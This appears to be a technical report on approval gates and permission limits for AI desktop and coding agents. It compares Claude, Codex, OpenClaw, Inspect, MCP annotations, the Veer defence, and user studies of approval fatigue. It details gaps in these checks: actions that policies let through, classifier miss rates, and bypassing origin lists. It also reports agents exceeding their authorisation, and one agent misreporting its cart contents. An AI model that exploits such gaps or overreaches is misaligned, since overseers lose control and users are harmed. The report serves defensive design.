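Users can withdraw permission while the agent is running. One command removes a single session's grants, and another suspends the whole driver until a restart. This is easier than in Hermes Agent, where a permanent grant can remain active after the user deletes it from the list.

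### Approval by application in Claude and Codex

Few people will write a manifest for a routine task such as sorting email. Anthropic and OpenAI offer a simpler limit, where the user approves each application when the agent first needs it. The user is still asked during the task, but the approval covers everything the agent does in that application afterwards.

Claude is Anthropic's AI model, and the company's desktop app lets it operate the user's screen. Anthropic's *Desktop application* explained in September 2026 that the user chooses between "Allow for this session" and "Deny". In sessions started through Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from a phone, the approval expires after 30 minutes. How much the agent can do in an approved application depends on the type of application, and users can't change these tiers:

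| Tier | Applications | What Claude can do |
|---|---|---|
| View only | Web browsers and trading platforms | Look at the application, without any input |
| Click only | Terminals and programs for writing code | Click and scroll, with no keyboard input |
| Full control | All other applications | Also drag, enter text and press shortcuts |

The tiers steer Claude towards more precise tools, such as a browser extension for web pages and direct shell commands, which have their own permission checks.

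The click-only tier stops the agent from typing commands in a terminal. But a code editor usually has a "Run" button, and clicking it may start a program that is already there. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, which covers the version that runs in a terminal, warned in October that approving a terminal or code editor is "equivalent to shell access". It also warns that Finder can read or write any file and that System Settings can change the system. The user can still approve all of these apps.

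By mid-November, Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* said some investment, trading and cryptocurrency applications were blocked by default, which is stricter than view-only access. Users can also add applications to a blocklist. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid transferring funds and deleting files, but it tells users not to rely on this training in place of blocking sensitive applications.

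The June 2026 documentation for Codex, OpenAI's agent for software work, describes no such tiers. Codex asks before using each application, and the user can choose "Always allow" to make the approval permanent. According to OpenAI, Codex may also ask before sensitive or disruptive actions, so it combines approval by application with a selective gate. It can't operate terminals or its own window, because doing so might let it get around Codex's security rules. It also can't approve security prompts on the user's behalf.

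A stored approval carries more risk if the owner is away. *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (MacRumors, May 2026) reported that users who enabled the feature could start tasks from a phone while the Mac's screen was off and locked. According to OpenAI's description that month, Codex temporarily unlocks the Mac, covers every display, and locks it again if someone touches the keyboard or pointer. These measures protect the Mac from a passer-by, but they don't stop the agent from making a mistake in an approved application.

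Businesses can make some of these decisions for their users. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, from November 2026, describes controls that let administrators allow or block applications on macOS and Windows. Administrators can block everything by default and list exceptions, and if two rules conflict, the block applies. They can also prevent users from storing "Always allow" approvals or enabling locked use, though locked use stays on in Codex wherever a user enabled it before the restriction. Anthropic did not offer screen control on its Team and Enterprise plans at that time.

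If the expense form is in a desktop program, both products could replace the 20 requests with one. The user would approve the program, and the agent could fill in the form. The approval covers the whole program, so whether the agent paused again at "Submit" would depend on the model or on an additional check.

### OpenClaw's timed permission and its removal

OpenClaw used to limit desktop control by time. In July 2026, control of a Mac was off by default. An owner or administrator could turn it on with a command for a set period, such as 30 minutes, after which it expired automatically. During that period, the agent could click and type without confirmation. There was also a setting that left control on permanently.

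The time limit kept an agent that needed the desktop for one task from still controlling it that night, when a malicious message might arrive, but it did not prevent a wrong click in the first minute.

By late November, OpenClaw had removed the timed permission. According to its documentation, there is now "no lease, expiry, or arm/disarm command". On a Mac, the setting that allows computer control is on by default. Once the user has paired the machine with OpenClaw, made the tool available to the agent and granted the macOS permissions, the agent keeps control until someone withdraws it. On Windows and Linux, users still have to turn the setting on themselves. OpenClaw does not ask users to confirm individual actions on any of these systems.

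OpenClaw can use Cua Driver on a Mac, where it runs the driver in unrestricted mode. Its developers explain that bounded mode requires a list of applications before launch, but their agent finds the applications and windows it needs as it works. They would have to approve broad groups of applications in advance or repeat in the manifest the rules they already enforce elsewhere. But those rules mainly cover whether an agent may control a particular computer, so an agent allowed onto a computer can use both its mail program and its banking program.

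A serious practical objection to manifests is that users may not know in advance which applications a task will involve, as when someone asks an assistant to "sort out my travel". Manifests suit repeated jobs with a known set of programs, like the overnight reports.

### Isolation in a virtual machine or container

Another way to set limits is to run the agent in a virtual machine or a container. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A container separates a group of programs from the rest of the machine but shares the core of its operating system. The agent clicks on a desktop inside the virtual machine or container, and the user can delete and replace that desktop.

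In October 2026, Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* recommended a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges. OpenAI publishes instructions for running a Linux desktop in a container on the developer's own computer, and Cua rents out isolated desktops in the cloud. Anthropic's consumer product does not isolate Claude from the user's applications in this way.

Isolation protects the host, the computer that runs the virtual machine or container, well against damage. If an agent deletes every file on an isolated desktop, the user loses only what was there and can start again from a fresh copy. Most clicks therefore do not need approval, and Cua offers unrestricted mode for this situation. The protection weakens if the user shares folders from the host, because the agent can then change the original files.

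A virtual machine doesn't protect the user's accounts. If the user logs in to their email inside it, the agent's messages go out from the user's real address, and deleting the machine won't recall them. An expense form has the same problem, because submitting it sends the data to the employer's server.

Anthropic's guide treats these risks separately. Besides isolation, it recommends keeping login details away from the model, limiting internet access to a list of permitted domains, and asking a person to confirm decisions with meaningful consequences. Isolation can therefore replace approval when an agent tests new software with invented data, but not when it has access to the user's email, bank or company accounts.

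### What the limits let through

An agent can still do harm in a permitted application. If it has access to a mail program, it can send a message to the wrong person or delete a folder without exceeding its limits. Cua's policy files can restrict the length of typed text, but a click contains no recipient or amount that a rule could check.

The effects can also spread to other applications. In Anthropic's example, a link in an approved email program opens in Chrome, which the user never approved. Claude can't see the Chrome window, but Anthropic can't stop the link from opening. If the address contains private data, opening it may send that data to whoever runs the site.

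Browsers are particularly hard to limit because a single approved program gives access to the user's bank, employer and social media. In Cua, a manifest can list permitted origins, such as the one for a company's web app. An origin is a combination of protocol, host and port. The dedicated browser tools can enforce this list because they can identify the page they are acting on, but the general tools for clicking and typing act on whatever tab is open.

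Cua's driver refuses to start if a manifest combines an origin list with general desktop input. Cua recommends running browser work and desktop work under two copies of the driver and restricting the desktop copy so it can't reach the browser. If the desktop copy runs in standard mode without a manifest, the agent can use it to type into the browser and bypass the browser copy's origin list. Even a correct list of hosts in a policy file can't stop a page from redirecting the browser after a click.

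Advance limits can work alongside the selective gate, which stopped 76% of harmful actions in the earlier invented example. If limits first block half of all harmful actions, and the gate still stops 76% of the rest, the two together stop 88%. In practice the gate may do worse on the rest, because those actions take place in programs the user trusts.

In a headless run, no one is there to approve actions, so the gate would have to refuse the submissions the user wanted as well as the harmful ones. A better solution is to give the agent no means of taking the consequential step. For example, an overnight agent can write its reports to an output folder without access to any mail program, and a person can read and send them in the morning.

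## Telling read-only from mutating operations on a desktop

Limits set in advance don't specify what an agent may do inside a permitted program. If a gate can't distinguish read-only from mutating operations in that program, it must either hold every operation for approval, including screenshots, or let some changes through without approval.

Holding every operation for approval would be tedious. In the expense-form example, the agent takes 20 actions. If it also captures the screen at the start and after each action, the user would receive 41 requests instead of 20, and 21 of them would only be for permission to look at the form the agent is filling in.

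Captures are easy to recognise. Scrolling, changes of focus and above all clicks are harder to classify.

### Tool name, argument and predicted effect

Software can classify a proposed operation by the name of the tool, by the arguments the model supplies, or by the effect it predicts.

Tool names work well for distinguishing read-only operations from mutating ones if each tool does one job. AutoControl, a server that lets AI models control a desktop, has roughly 90 tools. It has separate tools for reading the clipboard and replacing its contents, so a rule can allow the read and hold the replacement for approval.

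A rule that identifies risky tools by name has to list every name. AutoControl has at least five tools that click: at a point, on a matching image, on a piece of text, on a control in the accessibility tree, or on whatever a vision model picks out. Each tool also has a short alias, such as "click". A rule that lists only the full names could let the same operations through under their aliases.

An approval rule based on tool names can't separate read-only from mutating actions if one tool performs both. In Inspect, UK AISI's model-testing software, a single "computer" tool takes screenshots, types and clicks, depending on its "action" argument. Anthropic's toolset of August 2026 gives each action its own tool, so a rule based on names can separate screenshots from clicks, but not one left click from another, because all left clicks share the name "left_click".

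A rule on arguments can check the action, the key combination and the typed text, so it can allow Tab but hold Ctrl+S for approval. The main argument of a click is a screen position, which Anthropic makes optional. Without it, the click lands wherever the pointer is. Typed text has no specified destination either and goes to whichever field has the focus. The Delete key may remove a letter in a text field or a whole file in a file manager.

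To predict the effect, the harness has to combine the action with what is on the screen and what the user asked for. It may look up the label of the control under the pointer, or pass all of this to a second model, as Magentic-UI's action guard does. The table compares the three methods on a left click at the same point in three situations.

| What is under the pointer | By name | By argument | By predicted effect |
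|---|---|---|---|
| A search field | A click | A click at (512, 742) | Harmless |
| "Send" | A click | A click at (512, 742) | Needs approval |
| "Continue", after a shop has selected a paid extra on an earlier page | A click | A click at (512, 742) | Harmless, unless the judge knows about the extra |

Names and arguments give the same result in every row, so a gate based on them can only hold all three clicks or none. Prediction can separate the first two rows but may still get the third wrong.

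### Inspect's example policy, action by action

The approval policy in Inspect's documentation, which holds clicks and key presses but not typed text, is a good test of classification by argument. It has three rules, and Inspect applies the first one that matches:

1. If the action is "key", ask a person.
2. If the action matches "*_click", ask a person.
3. Approve everything else automatically.

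The asterisk stands for any characters, and a pattern must match the whole value. So "key" doesn't match "hold_key", and "*_click" matches "left_click" but not "left_click_drag".

UK AISI's *Standard Tools* lists ten actions for the computer tool. The policy requires a person to approve five of them: key presses and left, right, middle and double clicks. Inspect runs the other five automatically. Taking a screenshot and reading the pointer's position are read-only, but the agent can also type, drag and move the pointer without approval.

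The gap widens with newer models. Inspect's tool accepts all the actions in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's computer tools, and Anthropic's toolset now has 17 actions. The next table shows how the policy would handle them, assuming each reaches Inspect's rules under Anthropic's name for it.

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| A person decides | key, left_click, right_click, middle_click, double_click, triple_click |
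| Runs automatically and only observes or waits | screenshot, zoom, cursor_position, wait |
| Runs automatically and can change something | type, left_click_drag, left_mouse_down, left_mouse_up, hold_key, scroll, mouse_move |

The policy covers six of the 13 kinds of action that can change something. A drag can move a file into another folder. Pressing and releasing the mouse button as separate actions can have the same effect as a click. Typing into a document with autosave changes the saved copy.

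The policy is still partly reasonable, because typed text often does nothing outside the program until the agent presses Return or clicks a button, and both of those need approval. UK AISI also offers it as an example for agents in an isolated container with internet access, where the files on the desktop matter less than what leaves the container. On the expense form, the policy would produce 12 approval requests instead of 20 and would still require approval for "Submit". It is not enough for programs that act on a drag or on typed text alone.

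A stricter version names the reads and sends everything else to a person:

```yaml
approvers:
  - name: auto
    tools: computer
    arguments: {action: screenshot}

  - name: auto
    tools: computer
    arguments: {action: zoom}

  - name: auto
    tools: computer
    arguments: {action: cursor_position}

  - name: human
    tools: "*"
```

A developer could add "wait", which sends no input. The last rule also covers other tools, such as a shell. Without that rule, Inspect would reject every call that no other rule matched, which is safe but would stop the agent from doing much.

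If someone forgets to list a read-only action in this version, the user gets an unnecessary approval request, whereas a mutating action forgotten in the original policy runs without approval. This matters for updates because Anthropic says later versions of its toolset can add actions. The original policy would automatically approve a new kind of input unless its name happened to match one of the patterns, while the stricter policy would require approval until someone listed it. Under the stricter policy, the expense form goes back to 20 requests.

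Developers can also switch off actions they don't need, so that they have fewer to classify. Anthropic lets them switch off any of the 17, such as "hold_key", which few office tasks need.

Rules of this kind still depend on the tool names they receive. Inspect matches plain tool names by their beginning, so "computer" would also match a tool called "computer_files", although argument values must match completely. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records a fix, in the release of 31 October, to the tool name that policies receive for calls from agents that run their own tool loop. If a developer's rules used a different name for those calls, the rules wouldn't have matched, and the developer would have had to notice this. It makes sense to retest a policy after each update with one call of every kind.

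### Labels from the tool's author

Developers can rely on labels from the tools' makers instead of writing rules for every tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that agents use to call tools on separate servers. Its March 2025 revision introduced four such labels, called annotations. The project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains what they mean and how a client, the program that calls the tool, might use them.

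| Annotation | Question | Default | What a client may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the approval request if the answer is yes |
| destructiveHint | If the tool changes something, can it destroy as well as add? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
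| openWorldHint | Does the tool deal with outside systems? | Yes | Check the result for malicious content |

By default, clients should treat a tool without annotations as one that may destroy data, cause harm if called repeatedly, and bring in content from unknown sources. Many servers ship without annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

On a desktop, an honest developer would have to leave all four annotations on a click tool at their defaults, because a click may delete a file, place a duplicate order if the agent repeats the click, or post something on a website. The annotations describe the tool as a whole and can't change from one click to the next. In March 2026, contributors to the protocol were forming a group to discuss, among other things, whether clients should evaluate some annotations at runtime. That could help with clicks, but someone would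 still have to build a way to predict what each click does.

The specification calls all four annotations "hints" because nothing guarantees that they are true. A developer can mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files. Clients must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the proposal's review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise kept the annotations and let each client decide how much weight to give them. The maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee.

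Even a careful author may find a tool hard to label. AutoControl annotates all its tools and has a read-only mode that removes every tool not marked as read-only. Its screenshot tool can save the image to a file, so the right label depends on whether creating a file counts as a change. Splitting the tool in two would be cleaner.

AutoControl can also request confirmation before each destructive tool runs. If the client is too old to show the request, AutoControl logs a warning and apparently runs the tool anyway, so even an accurate label doesn't protect the user.

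### Codex's "writes" mode

OpenAI's Codex uses MCP annotations in an approval mode called "writes", which OpenAI added to the code on 7 July 2026. Vaughan, in *The Writes Mode*, describes the mode on the basis of that code change. When the model calls a tool, Codex makes these checks:

1. If the tool's author marked it as destructive, Codex asks the user.
2. If the author marked it as read-only, Codex runs it immediately.
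3. In every other case, Codex asks the user.

The check for destructive tools comes first, so a tool with both labels still needs approval. A tool with no labels falls under the third rule.

Before July, Codex had two modes for connected apps. "Prompt" requires approval for every call, and "auto" requires it only if the annotations indicate a risk. According to Vaughan, "auto" runs tools without annotations, even though MCP's defaults would treat them as destructive. Someone who connected an issue tracker had to approve every search or risk letting some changes run without approval. In the new mode, the agent can search freely but needs approval to create an issue.

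The writes mode also removes session and permanent grants, so each change needs a new approval. This avoids Hermes Agent's overly broad session grants.

The mode applies to connected apps and MCP servers. Separate settings govern shell commands and file edits, and Codex asks for approval for each application when it operates a Mac's screen. Suppose a user connected a desktop driver as an MCP server and chose the writes mode. Captures could run without approval if the driver's author had marked them as read-only, but every click and keystroke would produce a request. On a desktop, the mode would therefore amount to the strict gate, and the expense form would need all 20 approvals, with no session grant to reduce the number.

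If a tool's author wrongly labels it read-only, the user sees no approval request. If the label is missing, the user gets an unnecessary request, which is a minor annoyance in a conversation but a bigger problem in a headless run. Users can choose a mode for each app, so they can keep a stricter setting for servers they don't trust.

### Scrolling, pointer movement and focus

Hermes Agent requires approval for scrolling, while Magentic-UI always allows it. Most scrolling only moves the view, but some also changes state. In some programs, turning the wheel over a number field changes the number. A chat program may mark messages as read once they scroll into view, and some websites enable the "Accept" button only after the user has scrolled to the end of the terms.

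The proposed action often doesn't contain enough information to tell whether it is read-only or mutating. In Anthropic's toolset, a scroll needs only a direction and an amount. If the model gives no position, the scroll goes to whatever is under the pointer. The model can also hold a key while scrolling, and in many programs scrolling with Ctrl changes the zoom level.

Checking after an action doesn't always show whether it changed anything. Cua's *Changelog* (2026) reports that since June, its driver has marked drags and scrolls on macOS as unverified when it can't confirm that they had an effect.

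Changing focus directs input to another window or field, but it can also save data. Leaving a spreadsheet cell can save a half-finished entry, and some web forms save each field as soon as the user moves on. Focus also determines where the next keystroke goes, so if it moves after a user approves text for typing, the text may end up in the wrong program. Pointer movement can open a menu or a preview but rarely does more.

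The harness could require the model to give a position for each scroll, then look up the control at that position in the accessibility tree. It could allow scrolling over a plain document and ask for approval when the control is editable. In a program that doesn't label its controls, it would have to ask every time or accept the risk. A simpler option is to treat scrolling as mutating but let users grant it for the session. A grant limited to scrolling exposes them to far less risk than a grant for clicks.

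### Reads that disclose private data

A read-only operation may still reveal a salary, a diagnosis or a password. AutoControl's read-only mode keeps the tools that read the clipboard and recognise text on the screen, so the agent can read a password the user has just copied. Anthropic's "zoom" action returns part of the screen at full resolution, so the model may be able to read small text in a window left open in the background.

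The harm also depends on what else the agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three may follow an instruction in a stranger's email and send the user's files to an attacker. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a tool that searches email, whose safety can't be judged without knowing which other tools the agent has.

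Willison (2025) describes Tim Kellogg's scheme for labelling tools. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions, and blue if it can take a critical action that an attacker might want to trigger. The agent should avoid mixing red and blue tools.

Separating untrusted input from consequential actions could work for an agent with one tool for reading web pages and another for making payments. A computer-use agent has to combine the two to do its job. Its screenshots may contain a malicious page, and its next click may send an email.

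The harness could instead track what the agent has seen. Once the agent has captured private or untrusted content, the harness would hold any action that could send data out. In the email errand, the first capture shows an inbox of private messages, some from strangers. From then on, the harness would have to either recognise every click that could send something or hold every click, which would again mean four approval requests for a search.

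Limiting the agent to certain applications works better here. An agent that can capture only the expense program never sees the password manager, provided the harness captures single windows rather than the whole screen. The harness can also ask the user before it first captures each application. This adds one request per application, which most users can answer without knowing what the agent will click.

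### Batches and scripts

A model may propose several operations at once. Claude can return a click on a search field, some text to type and a screenshot in one response. Because such a batch can complete a multi-step task in one turn, Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to make that check before each action in the batch. If one action fails, the harness should skip the rest. OpenAI's built-in loop also has the harness run a list of actions in order.

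The harness can classify each action in such a list separately. But the model planned all of them from the same screen, and the first click may have changed that screen. A user who has to approve the third action should therefore see a new screenshot.

A harness can't divide a script into separate approval requests in advance. Hermes Agent runs scripts with a tool called "execute_code". According to Nous Research, a script can delete files or start other programs directly, without going through the check for dangerous shell commands. Hermes therefore requests approval once for the whole script in sessions that come through a messaging service or the API. If the user refuses or doesn't answer, none of the script runs.

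The rule is looser at the user's own computer. Even in manual mode, Hermes skips the approval if the user typed the request in the terminal or desktop app and is there to answer prompts. The script can then change files and start programs without approval, and Hermes asks only about the shell commands that the script sends through its terminal tool. Background jobs and tasks that the agent delegates to other agents still need approval for the whole script. A user at the keyboard can interrupt the agent, but a short script may finish before they notice a problem.

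With whole-script approval, the harness treats the script as one mutating operation instead of classifying each line. This is a sensible default, because one mutating operation it could reach is enough to make the whole script mutating. Suppose a script searches 50 messages and deletes those that contain a certain phrase. The user approves it once and may lose anywhere from zero to 50 messages. To judge the request, they would have to read the code and know what is in the mailbox.

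Inspect has a related problem with Codex. In what UK AISI calls code mode, Codex proposes a single call that runs a script. Inspect's policy reviews that call but not the calls the script then makes to tools on the host. By default, Inspect blocks those calls because the model never proposed them individually. A developer can allow them, but they then run without any review. Blocking is the better default because developers have to deliberately choose to allow unreviewed calls.

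### When "Continue" includes an earlier choice

A gate can miss preselected extras even if it reads every label correctly. Suppose an agent is buying headphones and the shop has added a warranty to the cart. Clicking "Checkout" then buys both. The same can happen with a preselected newsletter subscription or data-sharing setting that takes effect when the agent clicks "Continue" or "Save".

Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, studied this problem in web agents in September. They built a defence called Veer, which sits between the agent and the website and works in four steps:

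1. Veer extracts from the user's instruction what the user has authorised. Each item must quote the instruction, and nothing on a website can add to the list.
2. Before each action, a model predicts the consequences, including those of options that are already selected. It classifies the action as authorised, unauthorised or uncertain.
3. If the result is uncertain, Veer gathers more evidence and assesses the action again.
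4. If the action is unauthorised, Veer plans a correction, such as removing the warranty. It carries out the correction and checks each step. The agent then continues from the corrected page.

If Veer can't resolve the problem, it doesn't release the action.

Veer was tested on two existing benchmarks. TrickyArena has tasks in shopping, news, music and health, with 88 cases containing one deceptive design and 68 containing two to four. WebDecept combines 45 shopping tasks with seven deceptive scenarios, for 315 cases. In the main tests, the agent and Veer both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

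| Test | Defence | Deceptive outcome | Task completed | Completed without a deceptive outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one deceptive design | None | 29.5% | 80.7% | 60.2% |
| | Veer | 4.5% | 86.4% | 85.2% |
| TrickyArena, several designs | None | 54.4% | 66.2% | 38.2% |
| | Veer | 14.7% | 72.1% | 67.6% |
| WebDecept | None | 37.5% | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| | Veer | 0.3% | 41.0% | 41.0% |

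Without a defence, the agent often finished the task but also gave the shop something the user hadn't asked it to give. A user who checked only whether the headphones had arrived wouldn't notice.

The most useful result for designers of approval gates comes from a version of Veer that blocked unauthorised actions without correcting the page. In the cases with one deceptive design, the completion rate fell from 86.4% to 51.1%. The reported figures also imply that about 11% of the blocked runs still ended in a deceptive outcome, more than with corrections. Refusing the click on "Checkout" leaves the warranty in the cart, and the agent may not understand what was wrong. An approval request should therefore name the extra and offer to remove it. Some of Magentic-UI's testers wanted a similar third option besides approving and rejecting.

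Corrections are mutating operations too. Veer unticks boxes and saves settings without the user's approval. A strict gate would require approval for each of these clicks, while a selective gate might let them through as harmless, which is reasonable only if Veer's interpretation of the instruction is correct.

In another test, removing Veer's record of earlier pages lowered the share of tasks completed without a deceptive outcome from 85.2% to 77.3%. A judge that receives only the current screenshot may not detect that the shop added a warranty three pages earlier.

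The study has limits as evidence about desktop agents. Veer can read from a web page whether a box is ticked, but some desktop programs don't expose this information. On WebDecept, the agent with Veer completed fewer tasks than the unprotected one, partly because the benchmark specifies no safe way to finish in two of its seven scenarios. In the remaining 225 cases, Veer prevented every deceptive outcome and the agent completed 57.3% of tasks, compared with 50.2% without a defence. No people took part, so the results don't show whether a user would have spotted the warranty in an approval request.

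The results give a rough idea of how often a judge can miss such cases. With Veer, the rate of deceptive outcomes on TrickyArena was about 15% of the unprotected rate for one deceptive design and 27% for several. On WebDecept it was under 1%. If the selective gate in the earlier invented example missed 27% of harmful actions instead of 5%, it would stop 58% of them instead of 76%.

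## Whether people review what they approve

A strict gate avoids a judge's mistakes by leaving every decision to a person, so it protects users only if they read the requests. People who get many requests may stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic and Perplexity both called this problem a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

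The problem of people approving things without reviewing them is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of the research on consent dialogs and security warnings. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept a consent dialog with little thought if it looks like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few people noticed or understood the permission screens Android showed when they installed an app. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design, so people who click through one dialog may still read a better one.

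### What a 93% approval rate shows

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for software work, asks users before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, reports that users approve 93% of these requests, but gives no sample size or period. Hyrax reports from Anthropic's data that the figure was 97% by August.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If an agent mostly proposes sensible actions, a careful reviewer will approve most of them.

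*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and blocked 59.6% of the others, for an overall approval rate of 73%.

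Now suppose the same people supervised a better agent that overstepped only once in 50 actions. If they judged each kind of action as before, they would approve 93% of all requests and still block most of the overreach. That rate is not much lower than the 100% of someone who approved everything without reading. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how many harmful requests people refuse.

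### User studies of supervision

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to each decide on 12 requests, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the file the agent asks to send contains the raw invoice data. Each participant saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
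|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They didn't have the information they needed, and making 12 decisions is unlikely to have tired them. More detail helped, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

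Better requests also take longer to answer. At these median times, the 20 requests for the expense form would take about five and a half minutes with short descriptions and 11 minutes with the fullest design, compared with a little over three minutes at the earlier estimate of ten seconds each.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) appears to report on the same Magentic-UI sessions described earlier. Excluding runs that hit technical errors or ran out of time, the participant and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the tuna recipes in 5 of 10, and the aquarium ticket prices in 10 of 12. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

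The researchers later tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. They checked finished answers rather than approving clicks, so the results apply only indirectly to approval gates.

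In 14 of 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs when they supervised an agent. But they focused on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page, where a shop might have pre-ticked a box for a warranty. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, which often made them miss actions.

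*Are You Sure?* (2026) argues that when people delegate a task, their main question changes from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?"

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to replace most approval requests with a second model's judgement. It became the default on most paid plans in August, and from version 2.1.283 interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

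Many actions never reach the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. As of March, Claude Code sorted them as follows:

| Type of action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files, and anything covered by a narrow rule the user has set | Runs without review |
| Creating or editing files inside the project folder | Runs without review, because developers can check the changes afterwards |
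| Shell commands, web requests, external tools, starting other agents, and file changes outside the project | The classifier decides |

The second row still applied to version 2.1.288, which *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used in tests published in October. When users switch to auto mode, Claude Code drops any broad stored permissions, such as one that allows all shell commands, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

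The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, since a web page or file could contain a prompt injection. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent if something looks suspicious.

A quick first stage blocks any doubtful action, and a slower second stage reviews each block. If the second stage also blocks the action, Claude Code refuses it and tells the agent to look for a safer way. In an interactive session, it asks the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

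Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions:

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases in which the agent went too far | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

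The second stage greatly reduces unnecessary refusals but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude mistakes that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn approvals off, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

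In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Yan cites their benchmark as evidence that automated permission systems miss some actions they should stop.

### A direct comparison with human reviewers

Perhaps few users are the careful reviewers Anthropic has in mind. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test with 1,053 paid participants. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The participants knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the request did no harm.

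The participants refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Participants refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous requests, but fatigue only partly explains why. Even early in a session, participants approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may never have read the requests.

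The human reviewers would have added little to auto mode. They refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked from 89% to just under 90%.

Anthropic makes the product it was testing, and paid testers may care less about the outcome than people working on their own files. Still, the company seems to trust auto mode, since its staff told Willison that almost everyone there uses it.

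### Whether the coding evidence applies to desktop clicks

Most of this evidence comes from coding, where a command usually reveals more about its effect than a click does. A classifier that isn't given the results of earlier actions wouldn't get the screenshot either, so it couldn't distinguish a click on "Send" from a click on a search field. Including the screenshot would help, but would also expose the classifier to any malicious text on the screen.

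Mistakes may also be harder to reverse on a desktop. Auto mode allows edits inside a project partly because developers can inspect them later with version control. Few office programs keep such a detailed record of changes.

Human reviewers may do better on a desktop, where a request to press "Send" is easier to understand than a shell command. None of these studies measured how often people refuse a harmful click after dozens of harmless ones, so the 13.6% figure is a poor estimate for a gate on desktop actions.

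### When fewer requests catch more harmful actions

The earlier comparison between strict and selective gates used fixed rates for how often users refuse harmful actions. If people become less attentive, the rate depends on the number of requests. Let *a*(*n*) be the probability that a reviewer catches a harmful action among *n* requests. If the strict gate makes *n* requests and the selective gate only *k*, and *m* is again the share of harmful actions that the filter misses, the selective gate catches more if

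(1 − *m*) × *a*(*k*) > *a*(*n*).

Suppose, as an invented example, that a reviewer catches half of the harmful actions when there are 40 requests and 90% when there are only four, and that the filter misses 20% of harmful actions.

- The strict gate catches *a*(40) = 0.5, or 50%.
- The selective gate catches (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72%.
- The two are equal when *m* = 1 − 0.5/0.9, which is about 0.44.

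The selective gate is therefore better as long as its filter misses less than about 44% of harmful actions.

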